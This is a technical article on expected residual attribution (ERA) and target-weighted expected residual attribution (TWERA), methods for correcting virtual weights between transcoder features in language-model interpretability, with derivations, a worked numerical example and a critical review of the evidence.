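# Expected and target-weighted attributions as corrected global weights between transcoder features

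## Features, virtual weights and the problem of interference

Expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) measure how strongly one internal component of a language model drives another, over a large body of text rather than on a single prompt. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its parts. Both measures take a fixed number, calculated from the weights without running the model, and multiply it by a statistic of how the two components behave on real text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) named the two measures in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to correct the fixed numbers because many of the largest ones connect components that seem unrelated.

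### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both read the residual stream and add their output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs, and all the formulas below rely on this fact.

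MLP neurons are hard to interpret individually because each one tends to fire on many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and these directions overlap because there are more concepts than neurons or dimensions.

Transcoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. A transcoder is a much wider stand-in for one MLP: researchers train it to produce the same output from the same input while leaving nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. Each unit is a feature. The transcoders that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained on the small language model GPT-2 small had 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, which comes to 24,576 features for 768 dimensions. With $x$ for the vector entering the MLP and $a$ for the list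 of feature activations, the equations are

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Feature $j$ has an encoder vector $e_j$, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector $d_j$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Its pre-activation is the inner product of $e_j$ with $x$, plus a bias. ReLU sets a negative pre-activation to zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, which gives the activation $a_j$. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use, does the same with a learned threshold above zero. The transcoder then sums the decoder vectors of the active features, each scaled by its feature's activation.

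These features are often interpretable, which makes it worth asking how they connect. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the text that most strongly activated 50 random features of a Pythia-410M transcoder and found an intelligible pattern in 41 of them.

### Splitting an attribution in two

Take a source feature $i$ in an earlier layer and a target feature $j$ in a later one, at the same token. The target's pre-activation is $e_j \cdot x + b_j$, and $x$ is a sum of everything written so far, so each earlier part contributes its own separate share. The share of the source's MLP is the inner product of $e_j$ with that MLP's output. If the transcoder is a good approximation, its output can stand in for the MLP's, and its output is itself a sum over features:

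$$e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; \sum_k a_k \,(d_k \cdot e_j) + \text{constant}.$$

The term for $k = i$ is the attribution of the source to the target on this token:

$$\text{attribution}_{i \to j} = a_i \, V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j.$$

The activation $a_i$ changes from token to token, but the inner product $V_{ij}$ does not depend on the input once the two vectors are trained. $V_{ij}$ is called the virtual weight because it behaves like a weight from $i$ to $j$, although the model does not store it.

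In their derivation, Dunefsky and colleagues assume that the target is active, which lets them ignore the ReLU, and they leave out the constant bias. They also treat layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part of the layer, as multiplication by a constant, although the true factor varies with the input. The result is approximate because whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce is not attributed to any feature.

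Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that re-expresses the activations at one point in the network as a sum of features, do not allow this split. The path from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it goes through the MLP itself, and the slope of that path depends on which neurons are on, so both factors vary with the input.

Why want a factor that stays fixed? Suppose, write Dunefsky and colleagues, that an experiment on one input shows a feature for Polish last names helping to switch on some later feature. The experiment leaves open whether a feature for English last names would switch it on too, or whether on some other input the Polish feature fires and the later one stays silent. With fixed weights a researcher can at least list every source that would push the target up, including those that were off in the experiment. (The possible silence is harder, since it depends on what everything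 else contributes on the other input.)

One of their case studies comes close to this situation. They tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without looking at any text that activates it. Along the way they found a layer-6 feature whose largest virtual weights from layer 0 came from two features, one for Eastern European name endings such as "kowski" and "chenko" and one for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". So it was a feature for surnames in general. They then correctly guessed that the feature under study fires on semicolons in academic citations. They ran nine such blind studies, using prompt-specific attributions alongside the fixed weights, and by their own scoring two failed outright.

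### Cross-layer transcoders and three kinds of path

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as before, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. One feature, rather than one per layer, can then represent a signal that the model amplifies over many layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

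The virtual weight now has to collect everything the source writes before the target reads. Let $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ be the layers at which the two features read, and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. Then

$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_i^{\,\ell},\; e_j \Big\rangle .$$

The sum stops before $\ell_j$ because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. With an ordinary transcoder, the sum has only one term, $d_i \cdot e_j$.

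These weights belong to a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs, and which matches the original model imperfectly. With the largest 18L transcoder, the two models had the same most likely next token on half of a set of test prompts, chosen to exclude tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or that were too easy to predict.

On a given prompt, a source can affect a target by three kinds of path in Ameisen and colleagues' account:

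- residual-direct: the source writes to the residual stream and the target reads the result from the stream at the same token position;
- attention-direct: one or more attention heads pick up what the source wrote, transform it and carry it to where the target reads it;
- indirect: the source affects other features, and they affect the target.

$V_{ij}$ covers only the residual-direct path. One can also write virtual weights for the attention-direct path by putting the attention heads' matrices between decoder and encoder, but on a prompt these weights are scaled by both $a_i$ and the attention pattern, which changes with the text. Two features can therefore have a strong link on a particular prompt even if their $V_{ij}$ is near zero.

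### Why unrelated features have large weights

A transcoder has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, and this alone guarantees stray connections. At most $d$ vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so with millions of encoder and decoder vectors, nearly every pair will have a nonzero inner product.

Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03. Ten million features make close to fifty trillion pairs, and the largest inner product among that many random pairs would be above 0.2 by chance. Trained vectors are not random, and training presumably suppresses the most harmful overlaps, but it cannot suppress them all because it cannot set the virtual weights one at a time. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, rewrote a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional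 residual stream as virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model has 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for each parameter, so adjusting a parameter to improve one connection changes many others.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe this as weight superposition: if the features of two layers are in superposition, the weights between them must be as well. They trained a toy network to pass 100 features through a 20-dimensional bottleneck, where ideally each feature would connect only to itself. Then they trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies. The stray weights in one copy bore no relation to those in the other, which is what one would expect if they are accidents of how the features got packed.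 (The note is informal, and its authors ask for low confidence in all of it.)

Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as an interaction of this sort, running through the narrow residual stream, that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These weights are real connections in the network, not measurement errors, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs built to make a network fail. On ordinary text, though, Olah and colleagues treat them as noise that does not reduce the loss (the model's prediction error) and may increase it.

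If two features are never active on the same token in a dataset, a positive weight between them has no effect on that data, however large it is. The residual-direct attribution is $a_i V_{ij}$, which is zero when the source is off, whatever the size of $V_{ij}$. When the source is on and the target is off, a positive weight raises the target's pre-activation but not above the threshold, so the target's activation is zero and would still be zero without the weight. This argument fails for a negative weight, which may be what keeps the target off.

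*Circuit Tracing* argues along these lines that raw virtual weights are unsuitable as global weights, meaning weights that describe the model across all contexts. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which charts connections between a model's own heads and neurons instead of learned features, distinguishes the channels that the weights permit from the channels that one prompt uses. A large $V_{ij}$ is evidence only that the weights permit a channel.

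### What the raw weights look like in practice

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this problem using a feature in 18L that promotes the name of a game as the next word. They list its largest virtual weights by magnitude, positive and negative. A few make sense, such as those to another "say a game name" feature and to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Many of the rest are hard to interpret or have no clear link to games. The list alone could equally mean that the transcoder had learned poor features or that the model makes connections people don't understand.

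An appendix to the paper covers more features. The team sampled 1,000 features, with equal numbers from each layer, from those that were active on simple addition prompts and remained in the simplified graphs for those prompts. They computed the virtual weights of all the connections into and out of these features. They counted a weight as unused if the two features it connects were never active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training text.

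Small weights make up most of the distribution, and the smallest are very often unused. In many of the histogram's bins, the share of connections in use is in single digits. This is unsurprising, because if around a hundred of ten million features are active on a token, the average feature fires on one token in a hundred thousand, and two unrelated features that rare would most likely never fire together in 150 million tokens. But "a significant proportion" of the extreme positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile (the top millionth of the distribution), are also unused, though the text doesn't give the figure. If the size of a weight were a good guide to whether the model uses it, almost all of these feature pairs should have fired together at least once.

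Ameisen and colleagues call the result suggestive of interference, not conclusive. A connection might matter only on rare tokens that the sample missed. Large negative weights also often go unused, but there the lack of co-activation may be the weight's own doing. The sample is a narrow one too, because every feature in it came from addition prompts. When Turner and colleagues looked back at this work in 2026 they conceded that it had offered no further evidence that the unused weights were interference. (They also place the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the original appendix says 18L.)

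Their own small model provides a clearer example. Its largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Outputs, unlike features, have no threshold, so this weight slightly shifts the predictions, always in the wrong direction.

One response is to give up on global weights and trace each prompt separately. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which map the influences between features on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues offer two remedies that keep global weights. The first is to study only features that are active in a small domain, such as sums of two-digit numbers. The second is to keep all the features and multiply each $V_{ij}$ by a statistic of how the source and target fire together on real text. Many more of the game-name feature's top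 connections make sense when its connections are re-sorted by weights corrected this way.

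## Expected residual attribution: averaging over tokens where the target is active

On a single token, the residual-direct attribution of source $i$ to target $j$ is $a_i V_{ij}$. ERA is the average of this product over a dataset, with a zero entered for every token on which the target is silent. Ameisen and colleagues write it with an indicator $\mathbb{1}_j$, which is 1 on tokens where $a_j > 0$ and 0 on all others:

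$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}_j\, a_i V_{ij}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}_j\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}.$$

The expectation is an average over every token in the dataset. Tokens where the target feature is inactive add nothing to the sum but still count in the denominator.

$V_{ij}$ comes out of the expectation because it has the same value on every token. Over $N$ tokens, with $t$ as the token index,

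$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathbb{1}_j(t)\, a_i(t)\, V_{ij} = V_{ij} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathbb{1}_j(t)\, a_i(t).$$

A researcher can therefore compute the two factors separately. The weight comes from the trained vectors, and the other factor comes from running the model on text and recording which features fire. Using different text changes only the second factor. Separating the factors relies on treating layer normalisation as a constant, because a factor that varied from token to token would have to stay inside the expectation next to $a_i$.

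### A running example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tokens and a target feature T fires on 20 of them, ten at strength 4 and ten at strength 1. Five earlier features have a virtual weight to T.

| Source | $V$ to T | When the source fires | $\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}_T\, a_i]$ | ERA | ERA ÷ firing rate of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | at 3 on T's ten strong tokens | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| B | 2.0 | at 3 on 50 tokens, never with T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
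| C | 0.05 | at 10 on 500 tokens, including all 20 of T's | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | at 3 on T's ten weak tokens | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| E | −2.0 | at 3 on 30 tokens where T is silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For A, ten tokens at strength 3 make 30, which is 0.030 per token of text, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.015.

B and E have the largest raw weights by magnitude, and C has the smallest. ERA ranks A and D highest, with C slightly behind, and gives B and E zero. B's weight looks like typical interference, but E's negative weight may be what stops T from firing. A and D tie because the indicator depends only on whether T fires, not on how strongly.

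B adds 6 to T's pre-activation on each of its 50 tokens, but T is inactive on all of them, so the indicator makes B's attribution zero. Without the indicator, the average would be $\mathbb{E}[a_i]V_{ij}$, which depends on the source's mean activation and not on whether the source and target fire together. B would then get 0.30, C 0.25 and E −0.18, while A and D would stay at 0.015, so an unused weight would again rank first.

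### Where the average comes from

Ameisen and colleagues note that Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed this quantity. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also credits ERA to Dunefsky and colleagues, and only TWERA to Anthropic. The paper by Dunefsky and colleagues derives the attribution on a single token but does not average it over a dataset. The average is in an appendix to a post on the same work, published on 30 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

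Raw weights take little compute to calculate, so it would be convenient if they predicted which sources contribute most on real text. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, used mean attributions to check whether they do. For one later feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky ranked all the features of an earlier transcoder by raw weight and by mean attribution over a dataset, then counted how many features were in the top $k$ of both lists.

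| Later feature | Earlier transcoder | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in layer 5 | layer 0 | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| one in layer 8 | layer 2 | 30% | 25% | 14% |

Two random lists of 50 from 24,576 features would share about 0.1 features on average, so even the 14% overlap is far above chance. The post calls raw weights a decent estimator on this evidence. That seems generous for the layer-8 feature, where 43 of the 50 features with the largest raw weights are missing from the other list. The sample is also very small and not random, since it consists of two feature-transcoder pairs that had come up in earlier investigations.

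This test used the mean attribution as the standard for judging the raw weight, a substitute that is easier to compute. Ameisen and colleagues used the mean attribution in place of the raw weight.

The two groups may not have computed the same thing. The post describes the mean attribution of each earlier feature "over the dataset" and does not mention excluding tokens where the later feature is inactive. If those tokens were included, the quantity was $\mathbb{E}[a_i]V_{ij}$, which ranks B first in the running example. But the derivation in the paper assumes an active target, so the restriction may have been implicit.

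### Firing rate and conditional attribution

Write $p_j$ for the target's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active. ERA then splits into three factors:

$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = p_j \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[a_i \mid a_j > 0\big] \cdot V_{ij}.$$

The middle factor is the source's mean activation over the tokens where the target fires. T fires on 20 tokens, which is 2% of the total. A's activation is 3 on half of those tokens and 0 on the other half, so its mean is 1.5. The attribution is then $0.02 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.015$, as in the table.

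The product of the last two factors is the conditional expected attribution, which is ERA divided by $p_j$. It measures the source's average contribution per firing of the target, while ERA measures the average per token of text. The conditional value is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the target's activation. T's mean activation when it fires is 2.5, and A supplies 0.75 of that. ERA values are hard to interpret alone because they shrink with the target's firing rate. If T fired on one token in 100,000, which is not unusual for a feature in a large transcoder, the same contribution per firing would give an ERA of 0.0000075.

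The mean in the middle factor depends on both how often the source is active when the target is and how strongly it fires on those tokens. C is active on all 20 tokens where T fires, and A is active on half of them. A source that fired at 30 on just one of those tokens would have the same mean as A, 1.5, and with A's weight it would get the same score.

Both measures give the same order and ratios for the inputs of a single target, because dividing by $p_j$ scales all of their ERA values equally. In the table, the ratio of A to C is 3 to 2 in both columns.

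ERA and conditional attribution can, however, rank the outputs of a single source differently, because each target has its own firing rate. Suppose A also has a weight of 0.6 to a target U, which fires on 400 of the 1,000 tokens, including the ten where A is active. A's ERA to U is $0.030 \times 0.6 = 0.018$, slightly more than its 0.015 to T. Its conditional attribution to U is only $0.018 / 0.4 = 0.045$, against 0.75 to T.

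The right order depends on the question. Whenever A fires, it adds 1.8 to U and 1.5 to T, so ERA fairly describes where A's output goes. But A is inactive on 390 of the 400 tokens where U fires, so it explains very little about why U fires. The conditional value is better for finding targets that depend on A.

ERA generally tends to be larger for frequent targets. It can be no larger than $p_j\,|V_{ij}|$ times the source's highest activation, so a rare target has a low upper bound however closely it follows the source. A target that is active on 40% of tokens will also overlap with many unrelated sources.

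Feature scale also makes weights, raw or corrected, hard to compare. Doubling a source's encoder vector, bias and threshold while halving its decoder vectors doubles its activation and leaves its output unchanged, but halves all its outgoing virtual weights. Training does not fix this scale in the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, because their sparsity penalty uses the product of each activation and the length of the feature's decoder vectors, and rescaling leaves that product unchanged. A ranking of sources by raw weight therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. ERA avoids this dependence because the doubled activation cancels the halved weight.

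Doubling the target's encoder vector, however, doubles every weight into the target, along with every ERA and every conditional attribution. This doesn't change the ranking of one target's inputs, but it can change the ranking of one source's outputs.

### Signs and sums

Activations are never negative, so $\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}_j a_i]$ is never negative either, and ERA is either zero or has the same sign as $V_{ij}$. The correction can shrink a connection, enlarge it relative to others or remove it, but it cannot turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one or create a connection where the virtual weight is zero.

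For the same reason, the terms for one pair of features cannot cancel. Each token's contribution is either zero or has the same sign as $V_{ij}$, so the absolute value of the average equals the average of the absolute values. An ERA close to zero therefore means that the contributions are small or rare.

Averages of this kind are less trustworthy for sparse autoencoders because the factor that multiplies the activation also varies with the input. The effect can be positive on one token and negative on the next, so the mean may be near zero even though the influence is strong. Dunefsky and colleagues instead object that averaging loses information about single inputs. ERA loses it too, since nobody could tell from A's conditional value of 0.75 that A supplies 1.5 on half of T's tokens and nothing on the rest. With transcoders, though, the researcher still has $V_{ij}$ and can multiply it by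 the activation on any token of interest.

ERA also adds up across sources. Summing over all earlier features gives

$$\sum_i \text{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}_j \sum_i a_i V_{ij}\Big].$$

The inner sum is everything that earlier features contribute to the target on one token through the residual-direct path. The total is therefore the target's average residual-direct input from features over all tokens, with tokens where the target is inactive counted as zero. For T, the five values sum to 0.040, and dividing by the firing rate of 0.02 gives an average input of 2.0 per firing.

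In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, so this total is one part of the pre-activation. The rest comes from features acting through attention heads, from token embeddings, and from error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Any transcoder bias is added separately. T's mean activation is 2.5, so these other inputs must supply 0.5 on average.

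The average can hide large differences between tokens. On each of the 20 tokens, T receives 1.5 from either A or D and 0.5 from C, for a total of 2.0, but it fires at 4 on ten of them and at 1 on the other ten. The other inputs must add 2 on the strong tokens and subtract 1 on the weak ones, so the whole difference in firing comes from outside the residual-direct path.

Raw virtual weights have no comparable total. The five weights to T add up to 1.05, which is the input T would get if all five sources fired at strength 1 on the same token. That never happens in this dataset, because A and D never fire together.

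The total is useful because a ranked list shows only a few connections. The forum post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports that a feature is typically slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier ones, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect. A researcher who has the ten largest ERA values for a target can compare their sum with the total. The list is a fair account of the target's residual-direct input only if those ten make up most of the total. It is safer to total the positive and negative values separately, because values from different sources can cancel, even though terms within a single pair of features cannot.

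One can also sum ERA over the targets of a single source, but the sum means little because each target feature has its own scale.

### ERA as an average of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compare ERA to averaging all attribution graphs within a token position across many tokens. Such a graph has a node for each active feature at each position in the prompt, and an edge from a source to a target is the sum of a residual-direct part and an attention-direct part. To get from the graphs to ERA, one would

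1. keep only the edges that begin and end at the same token position;
2. remove the attention-direct part of each, which leaves $a_i V_{ij}$;
3. enter zero wherever the edge is missing because one of the features is off;
4. average over all positions in all prompts.

The indicator needs no separate step here, because a silent target has no node and so no incoming edges.

The attention-direct part would not average as cleanly. Its size depends on the attention pattern, and different heads can carry the same source to the same target with opposite signs, so terms for a single pair could cancel.

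The match also requires complete graphs, which people seldom look at. Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the model's output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. ERA includes everything that pruning would remove. If T often fires where it doesn't affect the next token, A's contribution there counts as much as anywhere else. An average over pruned graphs would count such contributions less, but it would take far more computation, because each graph needs a backward calculation through the model for every target node. ERA needs only the recorded activations and the fixed weights.

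## Target-weighted expected residual attribution

ERA ties A and D because its indicator ignores how strongly T fires. TWERA puts the target's activation in the indicator's place and divides by the target's mean activation:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

As in ERA, the expectations run over every token in the dataset.

One reason for the change, according to Ameisen and colleagues, is that small activations are often polysemantic. A feature that fires weakly may be responding to any of several unrelated concepts. For example, a feature for names of games might fire strongly on "chess" and weakly on various unrelated words. If these weak activations are numerous, ERA mostly describes what causes them.

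They offer no measurement of this for features. The nearest evidence in their paper is that higher activations of the model's ordinary neurons were more interpretable. There are also exceptions. When they traced how 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they grouped several features under Michael Jordan, and one fires more strongly on "synergy" than on his name. With that feature as the target, TWERA gives a "synergy" token more weight than a "Michael Jordan" token, although the weaker response is the relevant one on that prompt.

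### TWERA as weighted sampling

Imagine drawing tokens at random from the dataset, with each token's chance of selection proportional to the target's activation on it. The factor in front of $V_{ij}$ is the source's mean activation over the tokens drawn:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} = \sum_t q_j(t)\, a_i(t), \qquad q_j(t) = \frac{a_j(t)}{\sum_s a_j(s)}.$$

In the running example, T's activations add up to 50 (ten tokens at 4 and ten at 1). Each strong token is drawn with probability 4/50, or 0.08, and each weak token with probability 0.02, so 80% of draws land on a strong token. A fires at 3 on all the strong tokens and none of the weak ones, so its weighted mean is 2.4. Multiplying by its virtual weight of 0.5 gives a TWERA of 1.2.

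| Source | $V$ to T | Plain mean where T fires | Weighted mean | ERA ÷ firing rate of T | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| E | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now scores four times as much as D. C fires at 10 on every one of T's tokens, so the weighting doesn't change its mean, and it moves ahead of D even though it fires on half of all the tokens in the dataset. B and E stay at zero. TWERA and ERA are zero for the same pairs, since both can be nonzero only if source and target fire together on at least one token, so they differ only in the sizes they give the other connections.

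For any pair, the ratio of TWERA to the conditional expected attribution lies between the target's lowest and highest nonzero activations, each divided by its mean activation when it fires. For T these limits are 1/2.5 = 0.4 and 4/2.5 = 1.6, and the ratios for D and A equal these limits. With JumpReLU, the lowest nonzero activation can't fall below the learned threshold, so even the tokens where the target fires most weakly keep some weight.

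If the target has only one nonzero level, the two limits coincide and TWERA equals the conditional expected attribution. In general the gap between them depends on whether source and target rise and fall together on the tokens where the target is active:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\left(\mathbb{E}[a_i \mid a_j > 0] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j \mid a_j > 0)}{\mathbb{E}[a_j \mid a_j > 0]}\right).$$

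The first term in the bracket gives the conditional expected attribution. The second is +0.9 for A, −0.9 for D and zero for C.

Replacing ERA with TWERA therefore does more than add target weighting. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ also cancels the target's firing rate, which ERA keeps. This can change the ranking of a source's outputs. A's ERA to the frequent target U was 0.018, slightly more than its 0.015 to T. If U fires at the same strength on all 400 of its tokens, A's TWERA is 0.045 to U and 1.2 to T. Like the conditional measure, TWERA favours targets that seldom fire without the source.

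### Strong tokens and the size of an effect

A and D each contribute 1.5 to T on ten tokens, but A gets a higher TWERA because T fires more strongly on A's tokens. T is stronger there only because the inputs from outside the residual-direct path are higher.

A's contribution also doesn't have a larger effect downstream when T is strong. As long as T stays above its threshold, an extra 1.5 of input raises its activation by 1.5, and the resulting increase in what T writes to the residual stream doesn't depend on T's starting level. An estimate of a source's effect through a target would count such tokens equally, as ERA does.

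There is some reason to discount attributions near the threshold. T's activation is only 1 on D's tokens, so removing D's contribution of 1.5 switches T off and lowers its activation by only 1. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes more generally that attributions computed as if the target stayed on may overestimate excitation near the threshold. Using the actual drop in T's activation, A's effect averages 0.75 per firing of T and D's averages 0.5, a ratio of 3 to 2, compared with 4 to 1 under TWERA. The case for a discount as steep as TWERA's has to depend on the claim that strong tokens are more interpretable because they show more clearly what the target represents.

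TWERA adds up across sources in the same way as ERA. The sum is the target's residual-direct input from features, averaged with the same weights:

$$\sum_i \text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a_j \sum_i a_i V_{ij}\big]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

For T the five values sum to 2.0, the same as the unweighted average per firing, because T receives 2.0 from features on each of its 20 tokens. The weighting raises T's mean activation from 2.5 to $\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]/\mathbb{E}[a_j] = 3.4$, so inputs from outside the residual-direct path must supply 1.4 on average instead of 0.5. Sampling in proportion to the target's activation favours tokens on which the target's total input was high for any reason, so a source's weighted attribution can rise even if the source didn't cause the high input.

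### The covariance form

The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so TWERA can also take the form

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\left(\mathbb{E}[a_i] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j)}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\right),$$

where the covariance now runs over all tokens, including those where the target is silent. The first term is the source's overall mean activation, which has nothing to do with the target. The second measures how much higher the source's mean is under the weighted sampling.

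| Source | $\mathbb{E}[a_i]$ | $\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_T)/\mathbb{E}[a_T]$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 2.37 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.6 |

Covariance makes up nearly all of the factor for A and D, as it will for any rare source that fires mainly with its target. Half of C's factor is C's average level. If C fired on half of T's tokens, regardless of how strongly T fired, and on half of the rest of the text, its covariance with T would be zero and its TWERA would still be 0.25. That is close to D's 0.3, although D never fires without T. A high TWERA therefore doesn't establish that source and target are statistically associated, and it helps to look at the two terms separately for a source that fires on a large share of tokens.

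The first term keeps the bracket from being negative, so TWERA, like ERA, cannot reverse the sign of a virtual weight. Multiplying $V_{ij}$ by the covariance part alone would lower C to 0.25, but it would also move B from 0 to −0.3, making an unused excitatory weight look inhibitory.

### Rescaling features

Like ERA, TWERA stays the same when the source feature is arbitrarily rescaled but changes when the target feature is. Rescaling a feature means multiplying its activation by a constant $c$ and dividing its decoder vectors by $c$.

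| Quantity | After rescaling the source | After rescaling the target |
|---|---|---|
| $V_{ij}$ | divided by $c$ | multiplied by $c$ |
| ERA | unchanged | multiplied by $c$ |
| TWERA | unchanged | multiplied by $c$ |
| $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]\,V_{ij}$ | unchanged | multiplied by $c^2$ |

When the target's scale changes, only $V_{ij}$ changes. TWERA's fraction stays the same because the target's activation appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The last row of the table is TWERA without its denominator. That version would depend on the target's scale twice, through the virtual weight and through the activation.

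Researchers therefore can't safely make comparisons across targets with any of the three measures unless they first fix a scale for the targets. The TWERA formula doesn't include such a scale.

One convention is to divide by the target's own weighted mean activation, which gives $V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]/\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]$ and cancels the target's scale. A would then account for 1.2 of T's 3.4, or about 35%. Another is to take absolute values and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they calculate influence in attribution graphs. Applied to T's five TWERA values, this gives A 60%, C 25% and D 15%. The second convention hides how much of the target's activation comes from elsewhere, so A would keep its 60% even if attention heads supplied nearly all of T's input. The first is usually the better choice for comparing targets because it shows how much comes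 from elsewhere.

### TWERA on real features

*Circuit Tracing* demonstrates TWERA on the game-name feature in 18L. Ameisen and colleagues re-sorted the feature's connections by TWERA and plotted each one's raw virtual weight alongside. Many connections to unrelated concepts dropped out, but the two most interpretable connections from the raw-weight list remained, one to another "say a game name" feature and one to the ultimate frisbee feature. The researchers conclude that the virtual weights contained useful signal that interference had hidden.

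The evidence for this is a reader's judgement of one displayed feature. Nobody rated the connections without knowing which list they came from, and the paper doesn't count interpretable connections before and after. It compares TWERA with raw weights but shows no list sorted by ERA, so the comparison can't show whether weighting by the target's strength improved on the simple indicator. The authors also report that many extremely small virtual weights have strong TWERA values, so some of the improvement may have come from co-activation alone.

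The same team used TWERA in a companion paper to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises harmful requests. They followed the TWERA weights upstream from a general "harmful request" feature and found features that often corresponded to particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in the context of hacking. These specific features fired mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones typically fired in conversations where a user asked for something inappropriate. The team took this as a hint that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning later connects them to a general detector. They also followed the weights downstream and found refusal features deeper in the model.

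They checked this picture against attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights. This is better evidence than the game-name list because influence in a graph includes paths through attention heads and other features, which TWERA leaves out. But graph influence and TWERA are not independent, because features that recur in the same refusals will often be active on the same tokens, which raises their TWERA whenever the virtual weight between them is positive. The downstream search also compares different targets, so its ranking depends on how the features are scaled. The upstream search from a single feature doesn't have this problem.

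Ameisen and colleagues used uncorrected virtual weights to produce the clear global circuits for two-digit addition in *Circuit Tracing*, so these circuits are not further evidence for TWERA. They kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that TWERA values often diverge substantially from the raw weights, which they say makes the method sensitive to the dataset. The divergence alone doesn't prove this, because a large correction could still be the same on any reasonable sample of text. Their own method, WeightLens, uses the raw weights and describes a feature by the tokens that trigger it. It treats a connection from an earlier feature as meaningful only if its weight is an outlier, at a threshold of three standard deviations. The tokens that describe the earlier feature then become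 candidates for describing the later one, and WeightLens keeps only those that activate the later feature when the model runs on them.

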